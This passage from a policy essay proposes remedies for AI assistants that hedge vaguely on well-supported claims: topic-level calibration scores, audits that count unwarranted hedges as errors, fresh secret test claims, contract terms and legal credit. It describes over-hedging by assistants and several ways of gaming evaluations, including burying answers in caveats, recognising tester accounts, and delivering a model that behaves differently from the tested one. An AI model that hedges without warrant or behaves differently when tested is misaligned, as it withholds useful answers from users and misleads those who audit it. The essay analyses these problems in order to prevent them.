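Halving the blame is probably the hardest change to make, and it achieves the least. Adopting all the changes at once goes too far, because the assistant would begin to give definite answers on the 50 claims that are only 60% likely to be true. Users would get 30 correct answers and 20 errors, a net loss of 50 points by the weights they give to each.

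The overshoot disappears if the penalty applies only where the evidence supports at least 80% confidence. On weak claims, the threshold for a definite answer is then 9.5/13.5, or about 70%, so the assistant stays vague, as users would want. On strong claims the threshold is 48%, so the assistant answers. So reformers should penalize only unwarranted hedges, which requires someone to judge the evidence first.

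### Publishing scores by topic

The simplest way to raise the credit for correct answers is to publish a record of them. For each topic, the developer or an auditor should publish the average probability that the answers conveyed alongside the share of claims that proved true. A single overall score would hide differences between topics, since an assistant can be frank about chemistry and evasive about elections.

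A test can detect severe over-hedging with few claims. Suppose the evidence warrants 90% confidence in each of 30 political claims, 27 of them are true, and readers take the assistant to mean 60% on each. If 60% were the right figure, we would expect about 18 true claims, and 27 or more would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tests. This calculation requires independent claims, so they shouldn't all concern one election. Covering ten topics would require 300 claims. If each member of a politically mixed panel of twelve spent half an hour on each claim, the work would take 1,800 hours. A university or a large newspaper could afford that, and the expense would be trivial for a leading developer.

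A developer that publishes its own record can choose the topics, pad them with easy claims, or merge a topic where it did badly with one where it did well. An outsider should therefore fix the topics in advance. Newspapers will also want to rank developers by their results, which would bring back the incentive that contests create to distort answers. Publishing each developer's score with its margin of error would at least make it harder to celebrate a lead due to luck.

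### Treating an unwarranted hedge as an error

The usual audit of factual errors doesn't count vague answers as errors. An auditor can change this by using the ranges of reasonable credences that reviewers set for disputed questions, and recording an error whenever readers take the assistant to mean something outside the range. If the range is 85–95%, both "50%" and "100%" are errors. An assistant that calls every claim complicated would then have about 50 errors on the 100 disputed claims, all on the strong half, instead of none under the usual audit.

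Developers could adopt this scoring method in their own tests immediately, since many already pay people to grade answers. It costs more than checking answers against a list because someone has to read the evidence. Developers could game it by having the model state a good number and then bury it in caveats. Scoring what ordinary readers understood would help prevent this. The auditor should also score the reviewers, so that they don't set their ranges too wide.

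This remedy also has the fewest natural supporters. People offended by a false answer will press for a count of errors, but users who would have benefited from a plain answer mostly don't realize it, so a consumer group or a large customer would have to ask for the remedy on their behalf.

### Testing on claims that developers haven't seen

An outside tester can keep developers from training their assistants for the test by writing new claims for every round and publishing them only afterwards. Anyone can run such a test without permission, because the assistants are open to the public. The tester should ask questions the way users do, and from ordinary accounts, because a developer may recognise a research account and treat it differently.

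When a test is secret, a developer can't easily check the marking and can easily dismiss an accusation of over-hedging as partisan, sometimes rightly. The tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the claims and verdicts beforehand, which doesn't reveal them but lets anyone confirm later that they weren't altered. Once the round is over, it can also release all the claims and evidence and accept corrections. The main drawback is that each list of claims can then be used only once.

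Some outside audits would not help, because an auditor can thoroughly inspect a developer's security, or test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, without reading any of the model's answers about politics. If legislators or companies want an audit to cover calibration, they have to write that into the auditor's instructions, along with access to the version of the assistant that the public uses.

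### Conditions in contracts and credit in court

A large customer could make publication of topic scores a condition of purchase. This may be the quickest way to get scores published, because it costs the customer little and the developer could lose real money by refusing. Governments are the largest customers, but they are also the most dangerous ones to give this role, because an official might define calibration as agreement with the government. The contract should therefore require the developer to take part in a test run by a body that the purchasing agency doesn't control, and should not set a target for any particular claim. It should also require that the version tested be the version delivered. Otherwise the developer could submit a model that gives definite answers to the examiners and then deliver one that hedges.

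Courts could reduce the blame for honest mistakes. The Georgia court partly did this when it refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for releasing a program that makes errors, and gave weight to unrebutted expert evidence of the company's efforts to prevent them. Goldman points out that this approach suits OpenAI better than smaller firms, because OpenAI is large enough to set the industry's standard. A published calibration record would give courts a more definite measure of care than an expert's praise, and a small company could meet that measure. Legislators could specify that such a record counts in a developer's favour, and that a plaintiff may not use the mere existence of confidence data as proof of recklessness.

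The credit must have limits, because a good average can hide serious harm to one person. If 10,000 claims include 100 about named individuals, and the assistant gets half of those wrong, the errors add only half a percentage point to its overall error rate. Credit for care about named people should therefore depend on the record for claims of that kind. Good calibration on chemistry shouldn't earn it for the company that called Keene a murderer. The credit also shouldn't excuse a developer that ignores a warning.

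### Reviewing the method when a complaint arrives

Any developer could change how it reviews complaints about answers right away, with almost no effort. The reviewer would check whether the stated confidence was reasonable given the available evidence, then look up how often other claims with the same confidence proved true. If the assistant gave a claim 90% confidence and about nine in ten such claims have proved true, the developer would correct the error but leave the assistant's threshold unchanged. If only seven in ten have, the assistant is overconfident, and the developer should lower its confidence on the whole group.

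Staff can abuse this too. A company that judges its own method will be tempted to find nothing wrong with it, particularly when finding a fault would be expensive. It can guard against that by writing down in advance how many failures would count as a fault and sending a random sample of its decisions to an outsider. It should review a sample of vague answers in the same way, since most of them will draw no complaints.

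In the Modi episode, such a review would have started with the answers about Trump and Zelenskyy. Google could have asked Gemini the same question about a dozen leaders of different parties and countries, published the replies, and corrected any that claimed more or less than the evidence supported. The minister might have been just as angry, but Google could have shown him these results rather than just a statement that Gemini is sometimes unreliable.
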